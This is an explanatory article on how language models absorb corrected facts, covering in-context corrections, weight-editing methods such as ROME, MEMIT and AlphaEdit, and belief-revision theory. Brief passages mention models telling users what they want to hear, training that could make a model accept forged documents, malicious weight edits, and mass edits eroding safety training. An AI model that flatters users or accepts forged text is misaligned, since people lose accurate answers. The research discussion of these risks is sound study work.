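A user who corrects a fact usually wants the model to use the correction in later answers. Suppose a model's training text ended when Rishi Sunak was the British prime minister, and a user tells it that Keir Starmer has replaced him. If the user then asks where the prime minister's spouse was born, the model has to identify Starmer's spouse and then recall her birthplace.

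Feng, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) with 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They broke each problem into the facts it required and asked the model about each fact ten times. If the most common answer was wrong, they counted the fact as missing and supplied it in the context. A model passed only if its final answer was right and its reasoning used every required fact. The table shows the results for general knowledge, including a version in which the researchers mixed together the missing facts for 500 questions.

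| Model | No facts supplied | Facts for this question | Facts for 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 14.2% |

A few relevant facts helped the first three models enormously. The small Qwen model lost most of that gain when it had to find the facts among hundreds of others, while GPT-4.1 mini lost none. Llama hardly used the facts. It sometimes reached the right answer by luck, such as when a former officeholder and the current one had the same attribute.

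In programming and mathematics, supplying the facts helped much less. GPT-4.1 mini's pass rate on the programming problems rose only from 35.9% to 36.8%. Conflict between the supplied facts and the model's weights can't be the main reason, because models often used all the supplied facts and still wrote faulty programs. The study also uses "conflict" loosely. A model that gives ten different wrong answers about a fact doesn't know it, and may have no old belief to overcome. These results therefore probably make corrections look easier than they are when a model firmly holds the old fact.

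### Search and training on altered documents

Web search can supply information about events after a model's cutoff without any help from the user, which removes one major cause of denials like ChatGPT's. But a model whose weights make it confident that Machado never won the prize may not search. If it does, it may still reject what it finds, as ChatGPT rejected a sentence from a major newspaper that Earp had pasted into its context. Search results might have been more persuasive than a single sentence, since they can include several dated reports from different sources. They also bring in irrelevant text, which weaker models handle badly.

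Web search had not solved the problem by September 2026. Tom's Guide tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that month for *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* and reported that the latest models were not always the most accurate, although all of them could search the web.

Developers can also train models to rely more on the documents in front of them. If a model already knows a training document from pretraining, it can answer questions about it from memory and learns little about reading. The AllSpark Team (2026) therefore altered 3,515 public documents for *Learning to Learn from Context*, changing names and numbers and reordering lists. One model had answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document. After the team rewrote the standard, the model's score fell almost to zero because what it remembered no longer matched the text.

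The team then had a strong model answer each question twice, with the altered document and without it. They kept a question only if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the marking criteria, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the gap was at least 40 percentage points. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on the resulting 9,625 examples.

On CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to learn from long documents, the trained model's score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%, and to 24.6% after reinforcement learning. The final score is slightly higher than that of a Qwen model almost 70 times as large, but even the best model in the comparison scored only 27.6%. Missing one criterion fails the whole task, so many of these failures may have nothing to do with a preference for memory over the document.

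The altered documents used in this training contain false statements about real standards, companies and court cases, and the model learns to give the answers that those documents support. This is the right behavior when someone gives it this year's version of a handbook, but the training could also make the model more willing to accept a forged one. CL-bench does not measure this effect.

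## Overwriting a fact in the weights

A correction in a model's context has no effect once that context is gone. To correct a model for every user without retraining it, researchers have tried to find the weights that store a fact and change only those. An ideal edit that changed the model's answer for Australia's capital to Melbourne would work in every conversation, lead the model to say that foreign embassies are in Melbourne too, and leave its answers about New Zealand unchanged. Weight editing methods are good at changing the answer to a direct question, but much worse at the rest.

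### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, such as when they complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They took about 1,200 facts that each model got right, switched off parts of the network, and measured the effect.

Recall follows much the same steps as in Zucchet and colleagues' small models. First, the early MLP layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 words most strongly favoured by the activations at that token were related to the subject. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.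 Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right answer from the information gathered about Beats Music. Geva and colleagues observed this last step for 68% of the facts in GPT-2. Before this step, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words favoured at the subject's name.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to look for where a language model stores facts. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly, then added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They kept the noise and restored the original activations one token and one layer at a time. Restoring them at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered nearly half of the lost probability. MLP layers contributed much more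 than attention at that token, so the researchers proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts about the subject.

Models probably don't store facts only in MLP layers. Geva and colleagues found that some attention weights also link particular subjects to particular answers. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), models based on Qwen store facts more in attention than in MLP layers. An editing method that changes only MLP layers may therefore leave traces of the old fact in attention weights.

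### The ROME update

An MLP layer contains two grids of weights. The first converts the activations at a token into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second, W, converts the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the activations. At the last token of "Australia", for example, the key identifies the country and the value adds information about it. To make the model give a different city as Australia's capital, an editor can change W so that the same key produces a different value.

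Meng and colleagues call their method rank-one model editing, or ROME. It computes Australia's key, k*, by averaging over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. Then, still without changing the weights, it searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Melbourne" without much changing how it continues "Australia is a".

The new weights, W', have to satisfy W'k* = v* exactly while changing the values of all other keys as little as possible. Let K be a grid with the old keys as its columns, and let D = W' − W be the change. ROME minimises the total squared disturbance, ‖DK‖², subject to Dk* = v* − Wk*. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives

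D C = Λ k*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

Here Λ is an unknown column of numbers, and C is the second-moment matrix, which records how strongly the old keys point in each direction. ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives D = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Putting this into the constraint gives Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), and so

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, so each key's value is a copy of the key. Australia's key is (1, 0), and its new value should be (0, 1). The gap v* − Wk* is (−1, 1), and the formula gives a W' with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Australia's key now produces (0, 1). Mongolia's key, (0, 1), is at right angles to Australia's, so it still produces (0, 1). New Zealand's key, (0.8, 0.6), is similar to Australia's, so its value also changes, from (0.8,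 0.6) to (0, 1.4), which is 80% of the change meant for Australia.

An edit therefore spreads to facts with similar keys, whether or not they logically depend on the edited one. After an edit to Australia's capital, the model should also change its answer about where Australia's parliament sits and keep its answer about New Zealand's capital. But a question about "Parliament House" may produce a key very different from Australia's, so the edit could fail to change the answer.

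### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME edits one fact in one layer. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once. It collects the new keys in a grid K₁ and the gaps between their target and current values in a grid R, then computes

change = R K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C now includes a factor that sets how heavily the old keys count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME makes the new fact an exact requirement, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared errors on old and new facts together. In the two-number example, MEMIT's formula would move Australia's value only halfway to its target.

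MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. Making 10,000 edits with true facts this way raised GPT-J's accuracy on those facts from 26.4% to 96.7%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row lowered it from 26.4% to 21.0%.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present in *AlphaEdit*, is meant to protect existing knowledge more strictly. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, K₀, and computes a matrix P that removes from any change Δ the part that would act on those keys. This makes ΔPK₀ zero, so

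(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the protected keys keep their values. AlphaEdit then fits the new facts using only the directions that remain, with a penalty for disturbing earlier edits.

The table continues the two-number example. It shows how much of Australia's change each key receives under ROME with C as the identity, under ROME with C weighting New Zealand's direction ten times as heavily as the perpendicular direction, and under a projection that fully protects New Zealand's key.

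| Key | ROME, C is the identity | ROME, New Zealand's direction weighted | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New Zealand (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Mongolia (0, 1) | 0 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

Protecting New Zealand shifts the disturbance to Mongolia. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for harmless changes, but that room is still finite. Almost every direction is used at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the sampled keys barely use it.

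### What the standard tests measure

Researchers usually judge an edit by its reliability, generality and locality. If f is the original model, f' the edited one and o* the new answer, the definitions in Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, amount to

- reliability: f'(q) = o* for the question q that states the edited fact
- generality: f'(p) = o* for a rewording p of that question
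- locality: f'(u) = f(u) for an unrelated question u

Each score is the percentage of questions that pass. None of the three tests checks whether the model's credences in related claims change as probability theory requires.

Many papers apply looser versions of these tests to CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts from the ROME paper. An edit passes for reliability or generality if the new answer is more probable than the old one. It passes for locality if the true answer for similar subjects is still more probable than the inserted one. The table gives results from the ROME paper for single edits and from Fang and colleagues for 2,000 sequential edits.

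| Model and method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME, single edits | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME, 2,000 edits | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each of the three tests compares two answers, so choosing at random would score 50%. After 2,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, Llama 3 scored close to that. AlphaEdit did far better, but its locality score still fell by more than 20 points. The proof that AlphaEdit preserves knowledge covers only the sampled keys, which may not include the subjects in the locality test.

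These scores can also make an edit look better than it is. If "Melbourne" has a probability of 2% and "Canberra" 1%, the edit passes on CounterFact, although the model would probably say neither. Another problem is teacher forcing, in which the test software supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "University of Michigan", the model is given "University of" before it predicts "Michigan". *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yang and others as showing that this practice is misleading.

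Ren and colleagues let the edited models write their own answers and had another language model judge the meaning. On a set of factual questions called zsRE, AlphaEdit's reliability was 69.5%, compared with 94.5% in Fang and colleagues' tests. The versions of Llama and the number of edits also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. But the methods often failed after just one edit, when damage from earlier edits can't be the cause. On a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering, single edits succeeded 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. Sometimes the edited model produced the right next token, but its reasoning then led it back to the old fact.

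### Consequences that do not follow

An edit can pass all three tests and still leave the model's beliefs inconsistent. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues created a test of ripple effects, the changes in other facts that should follow from an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among several studies showing that edits do not spread properly to related knowledge. In tests by Jung and colleagues on a benchmark from Cohen's work, AlphaEdit scored 98% for reliability but only 48% for generality and 29% for locality.

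Ren and colleagues measured a similar property, portability, using questions that call a subject by another name, reverse a relation or require further reasoning. On the DeepSeek model, portability was 4.4% before editing, 18.0% after a single edit with ROME and 8.9% with AlphaEdit. A system called SCR, which leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new fact into the context, scored 41.9%. Even with the fact in its context, the model got most of these questions wrong, so some of the difficulty lies in the reasoning rather than the editing.

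A particular weakness of these edits is that they work in only one direction. The ROME paper acknowledges that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A question that starts from Seattle uses a different key from one that starts from the Space Needle. Ordinary training has a similar problem, known as the reversal curse.

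### The original fact survives

Changing a single layer can override a fact, which is puzzling if the model stores that fact in several places. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Peter Hase and others changed facts by editing weights away from where localization methods had found them. But in the original ROME experiments, edits worked best in the middle layers that causal tracing had identified. The two results are compatible if an edit can override a fact without replacing it, but then a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

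Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits replace facts or suppress them. They used ROME and MEMIT to insert false facts from CounterFact into three models, for example that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then trained masks that set some of the weights in an edited layer to zero. Each mask had to make the original answer more probable than the new one, remove few weights, and otherwise keep the model's output close to the original's. For each combination of method and model, they trained one mask on many edits, then applied it to other edits.

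| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Original answer preferred again | Same top answer as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7.2% of the time. The mask couldn't have contained the original answers to the new questions, because it was the same for every fact and had been trained on other people and places. It could have learned which answers are common for each kind of question, since the training and test edits covered the same ten relations. But that would hardly be enough to restore the model's previous top answer in 60% to 78% of cases, so most of the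 old facts must have remained in the weights.

The researchers also measured how much each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the signal from the edited layer about 35 times as strong as it had been for the original fact. Attention in later layers then favoured the new answer so heavily that its average probability was 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. The later MLP layers behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edit overwhelms the old fact by drawing too much attention to the new one.

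When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask while making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most of the edits evidently relied on the weights the mask removes, but more than a third still worked, so the researchers' conclusion that edits need those weights is too strong. A mask of this kind could help defend a model against malicious edits, but it also means that someone who uses ROME or MEMIT to remove dangerous information can't assume the information is gone. Holmov and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

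### Damage from repeated edits

A developer would have to edit a model repeatedly to keep it up to date. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when researchers used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects grew steadily worse. The model also forgot some of the earlier edits, though with ROME it forgot almost three times as many.

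AlphaEdit delays the damage caused by repeated edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed its main results for 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed the models' general abilities and changed which requests they refused, so the damage can extend to safety training. AlphaEdit's advantage was not consistent on newer models. On Llama 3.2 1B, 2,000 edits reduced locality from 85% to 60%.

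Ren and colleagues found a sharper contrast between methods on mathematical reasoning. Ten ROME edits lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average, and 100 edits brought it close to zero. With AlphaEdit, 100 edits barely reduced accuracy.

They offer a theory of why small edits can do so much damage. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction, they compare the shift an edit causes with the usual size of the activations:

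R = √n × |shift| / σ

where n is the number of texts in the sample and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations in that direction. If an edit shifts the activations by 0.002 where their typical size is 0.001, R is 2 and the edit swamps the original signal. Where the typical size is 10, the same shift gives an R of only 0.0002. In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was about 40 million times as strong as the weakest. If every edit pushed the same way, R would also grow in proportion to the number of edits.

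The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that the weakest directions matter to the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues do not assume this. Their evidence for a link with behaviour is that, as edits accumulated, R correlated negatively with reliability for ROME (−0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96), though not clearly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Two quantities that both change with the number of edits will often correlate even if neither affects the other. The researchers describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their results do not rule out better methods of editing weights.

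### Replies from researchers who edit models

One response is to keep the new facts outside the weights. Jung and colleagues designed LightEdit for lifelong editing, in which corrections keep arriving while the model is in use. LightEdit stores each correction as a sentence in an external memory. When a question arrives, it retrieves the most similar corrections, and a small classifier discards the irrelevant ones. If none are left, the original model answers as usual, which is why corrections almost never change the answers to unrelated questions. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the remaining corrections to the context and lowers the probability of the first token of the answer the model would have given from its weights.

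On the ripple-effect benchmark where AlphaEdit did poorly, LightEdit scored 96% for generality and nearly 100% for locality. But LightEdit depends on retrieving the right correction, and a question about visiting parliament might not retrieve a sentence about Australia's capital. If the memory is disconnected, the model will say "Canberra" again.

In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) also retrieve corrections, but they first train the model to reason from them. A stronger model uses an edited fact or an altered article to write worked answers to multi-step questions. The researchers fine-tune the weaker model on these answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. The training teaches a general skill, so a new correction needs no further change to the weights.

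With Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, this method scored 93.6% for reliability, 89.5% for generality and 93.6% on neighbouring subjects, compared with 92.4%, 81.8% and 67.9% for AlphaEdit. Retrieval without the training scored only 55.1% for reliability, so the training accounts for much of the gain. The method could also use corrections written as ordinary prose. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all scored zero on these because they need a separate subject, relation and answer. The method took about a fifth longer than AlphaEdit to answer a question.

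Neither of these two replies writes the new fact into the weights, so neither does much to defend weight editing. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) defend weight editing itself in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, arguing that some of its failures come from the type of model. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so when it processes "Australia" in "Australia's capital is", it does not yet have the words that identify which fact the sentence is about. A diffusion language model fills in blanks anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that such a model combines the subject with the relation in its first layer, so differently worded questions about one fact produce different keys.

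Their editor therefore makes several versions of one statement by hiding the answer, some of the words expressing the relation, or the subject. It finds one value that works across all the forward versions and another for the reverse, then writes both into the early MLP layers. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one diffusion model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another, while published editors for ordinary models had improved it by less than three percentage points. When the edited models answered natural questions in their own words, only 32.5% and 44.6% of the answers they had previously got wrong became at least partly correct.

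## What rational revision would require

A weight edit can make a model name Melbourne as Australia's capital, but it doesn't specify how Melbourne came to be the capital. Parliament might have moved there last year, or Melbourne, where parliament sat until 1927, might have stayed the capital and Canberra might never have been built. Foreign embassies would probably be in Melbourne either way, but Canberra's population would depend on which history is true. To judge an edit, researchers need a standard for what the model ought to believe afterwards. Philosophers have developed two such standards, AGM theory for beliefs that someone either has or lacks and Bayesian updating for degrees of belief.

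### Giving up as little as possible

AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything the sentences logically imply. No person or model works out every consequence of what it believes. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took K to contain what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they actually believe it (*Logic of Belief Revision*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

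The theory has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K * p, adds p while keeping the whole set consistent. If ¬p means "not p", then

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose K contains "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia has only one capital", which together imply that Melbourne is not the capital. Anyone who wants to add "Melbourne is the capital" must first drop at least one of them. Logic alone can't determine which, so AGM theory ranks beliefs by entrenchment, roughly how useful they are for explanation and inquiry. One should drop the least entrenched beliefs first, which usually means giving up a single fact before a law of nature.

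Two people with the same beliefs can therefore revise them differently. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal politician, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy only because he thinks she will follow the party. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to. So a model's answers before an edit are not enough to determine what its answers should be afterwards.

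Giving up as little as possible can also preserve too much. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she had a child. Under one disputed AGM principle, the reader should again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel. The principle goes wrong because the belief set K does not record where each belief came from.

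### Core and peripheral beliefs

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that experience tests our beliefs together rather than one at a time. When a prediction fails, at least one of the beliefs behind it must be false, but we have some choice about which to give up. We could keep any belief by changing enough others, and no belief is immune to revision. In practice we change our beliefs as little as possible. If we expect to see brick houses on Elm Street and find none, we stop believing they are there and leave physics and logic alone.

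*The Web of Belief* (1978), which Quine wrote with Joseph Ullian, illustrates the choice with a murder. A detective believes that one of three suspects, Abbott, Babbitt or Cabot, is guilty. A hotel register clears Abbott, and Babbitt's brother-in-law vouches for him. Television footage then clears Cabot, so the detective's beliefs can't all be true. The weakest of these beliefs are that the brother-in-law is honest and that nobody else stood to gain from the murder. Quine and Ullian recommend suspending judgement on whether Babbitt is innocent and whether the murderer is one of the three. Rational revision can therefore end in doubt, but editing a model's weights always installs an answer.

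They also accept that a strong, long-unchallenged theory can occasionally outweigh a single observation, so resistance to correction isn't always a fault. Some of a language model's beliefs are also hard to override, but partly because the training text frequently pairs two terms, which can entrench a fact. In the models that Gottesman and colleagues trained, this took only about one pass through the text. An advertising slogan could become entrenched this way even if no other belief depended on it.

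### Updating degrees of belief

On the Bayesian view, someone who learns E should replace their credence in A with the credence they already had in A on the assumption that E is true:

new P(A) = old P(A | E)

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bayesian updating, roughly, as the smallest change that accommodates the evidence, so the Bayesian standard is conservative in much the same way as AGM theory. Supporters of the Bayesian standard argue that anyone who breaks the rules of probability could be led to accept bets that, taken together, are certain to lose money.

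If the evidence is uncertain, a version due to Richard Jeffrey applies:

new P(A) = P(A | E) × new P(E) + P(A | not E) × new P(not E)

Suppose a model's credence that the embassies are in Melbourne is 0.9 given that the capital has moved there and 0.02 given that it has not. An edit that raises its credence in the move to 0.95 should raise its credence that the embassies are there to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.86.

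A credence also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give 50%, but one more head raises the probability to 60% in the first case and only 51% in the second. To specify a rational edit fully, a researcher would have to say both what the model should believe and how firmly it should hold that belief.

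### Why editors have no answer key

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase, Hofweber and colleagues use Bayesian updating as their standard and describe twelve problems with applying it to language models.

The right conclusion to draw from evidence depends on background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple is evidence about ravens. If the apple is the last unobserved object in the world and every raven so far has been black, it proves the claim. If billions of objects remain unobserved, it is very weak evidence. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple and both be rational. Likewise, when an edited model gives a surprising answer, it may have revised its beliefs badly or it may have started from unusual assumptions.

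*BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, partly avoids this problem by using the model's own assumptions. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.2, and assigns a piece of evidence a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the claim after seeing the evidence should be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 0.43, and researchers can compare that with the probability it reports. This tests only consistency, so a model with absurd assumptions could still do perfectly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured such consistency in five families of pretrained models, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that it rose with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.906.

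Another problem is that new information can be true in many possible worlds. If a model is told that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the world most similar to our own, and one version of AGM theory uses the same idea. But it is unclear which of these worlds is most similar, so nobody can say what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American. The difficulty is worse for core beliefs. To test their methods on a claim as far-reaching as the moon being made of cheese, researchers would have to decide whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it.

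Edits also lack context, because an editing method receives only the new sentence. A person who heard that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and whether someone had moved the tower. Standard AGM theory requires accepting any new sentence, while some later theories require rejecting one that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs. A developer correcting a model wants it to accept the correction, but a chatbot should sometimes reject what a stranger tells it. Hase and colleagues point out that tests of editing do not distinguish these situations.

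Hase and colleagues also doubt that models have learned how to revise beliefs. The pretraining text and the judgements of the people who rate answers stay fixed during training, so nothing requires a model to revise its beliefs when the world changes. An edit that makes "Melbourne" more probable is a little more training in prediction, and there is no obvious reason why it should lead to a wider revision. They acknowledge some evidence to the contrary, since models can learn to rely more on some sources than others.

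One remaining problem is that keeping beliefs coherent takes computation that a model could use for other tasks. Test questions are also hard to write because even experts may disagree about the answers, such as how much more likely a new species is to be venomous if it is a vertebrate. Many supposed facts in existing tests are vague, such as the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Most tests also replace a model's true answers with false ones, which an earlier study found easier than correcting its mistakes. The last two problems concern whether a model is an agent rather than a simulator or a database.

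### Two ways to express a credence

A model can be 80% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia in two ways. It can give the word "Canberra" a probability of 80%, or it can always write "Canberra, I am 80% sure." If an edit to the model raises the probability of the word to 95%, the model may still write that it is 80% sure. Hase and colleagues say that nobody knows which reflects what a model believes, and post-training may change the answer.

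Later experiments with coin tosses show that a model's next-token probabilities can follow evidence more closely than its estimates do. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models with 8 billion to 397 billion weights either a written-out series of tosses or other information, such as the number of heads and tails or a stated probability. It measured how closely the models' answers followed this information, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In Llama 3.1 8B, the next-token probability scored 0.74 for following a series of 64 tosses but only 0.01 for following a stated probability. When Llama and two other small models estimated the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, their estimates scored no more than 0.32 for following the same series.

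The researchers then added new tosses to see how firmly the models held their estimates. A series of 64 tosses should count for as much as 64 new ones, whether it is written out or summarised. Across the nine models, it counted for as much as 20 to 53 new ones when written out and 9 to 151 when summarised. Larger models were no closer to 64. But when models first wrote the counts into the context while reasoning, the series counted for 58 to 67 in both forms.

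Li and colleagues conclude that these models represent an answer without the evidence behind it, and compute their confidence in it by rereading the text. If so, a belief edited into the weights is a problem because the context contains no evidence to reread. The researchers did not test weight edits, but they used steering to give models the estimate that a longer or more one-sided series of tosses would have produced. In both of the 8-billion-weight models, sixteen new tosses undid the change, while an unrelated passage of the same length did not.

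### An invented world with known answers

Hase and colleagues avoided many of the problems they had identified by inventing a world in which they could calculate what a rational agent would believe. They took names from Wikidata, a public database, and linked ten relations in five pairs. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. For each fact they generated ten sentences, of which at least six gave the same main answer and the rest could differ. They also added sentences with "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". The text had 204 million tokens and covered 100,000 facts. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on about five passes through this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

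They then fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, mainly by counting sentences. For a particular person,

P(university) = (1 + sentences naming it) / (total of the same quantity for all universities)

The 1 gives every university the same small starting weight. The probability of an occupation is then an average over the places where the person might have studied:

P(occupation) = sum over universities of P(occupation | university) × P(university)

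Suppose Arthur Green can only have studied at Harvard or Yale, and eight sentences name Harvard while two name Yale. An edit then changes the answer to Yale. The researchers treat an edit as if it added just enough new sentences to give the new answer a probability of at least 95%, which here takes 168 sentences. Suppose also that 20% of Harvard's graduates and 80% of Yale's are politicians, and the rest are film producers.

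| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at Harvard | 9/12 = 75% | 9/180 = 5% |
| Studied at Yale | 3/12 = 25% | 171/180 = 95% |
| Is a politician | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35% | 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 77% |

Green's most likely occupation should therefore change from producer to politician.

The researchers edited the language model with a small LoRA correction to its MLP layers, made in 40 gradient steps. They describe this method as extremely similar to ROME. For edits that should have changed a second fact about the same subject, the next table shows how often the language model's answer matched the Bayesian model's.

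| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

A model that kept its old answers would score close to zero on the dependent facts, because the Bayesian answers had changed, and that seems to be what happened. In one case, the researchers changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University, which in this world should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not change her occupation to politician. It did not even accept the statement that the new fact "is true".

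### How much the test proves

The language model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. Even before the edits, it hadn't properly learned what words like "not" and "and" mean, so its failure to affirm that the new fact "is true" is weak evidence about editing. But in tests of ripple effects, much larger models also fail to carry edits through to related facts, so size can't be the whole explanation.

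The researchers also tested only one editing method, which trained the model on a single sentence because their invented language had no paraphrases. Models can use facts more readily when they learn them from varied text, so the result may not apply to editing methods that train on such text.

People's beliefs are incoherent too, and it would be irrational for anyone to spend all day working out the consequences of one surprising fact. This excuses a model for missing remote consequences, but it is a weaker excuse for missing the change of occupation, which follows in one step from a pattern found throughout the training text.

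The Bayesian model has a more serious problem. Its formula for Coates's occupation uses where she studied and what other graduates do, but not sentences about her own occupation. Someone who had read several times that she was a producer would have good reason to keep believing it after learning that she went to a different university. The formula is right for the invented world only because that world's creators made occupations depend on universities in this way. They acknowledge giving the Bayesian model these dependencies instead of making it discover them. The language model had to infer them from the text, so its answers might have been reasonable given different background beliefs.

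The 1% figure is therefore strong evidence that this kind of edit changes one answer without causing any wider revision, but weaker evidence that keeping the old occupation was irrational.

### Whether models can learn to revise

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that current models can update their beliefs effectively when the evidence is in their context, if they can reason at length and, where necessary, run code. When playing twenty questions, earlier models needed outside software to do much of the updating.

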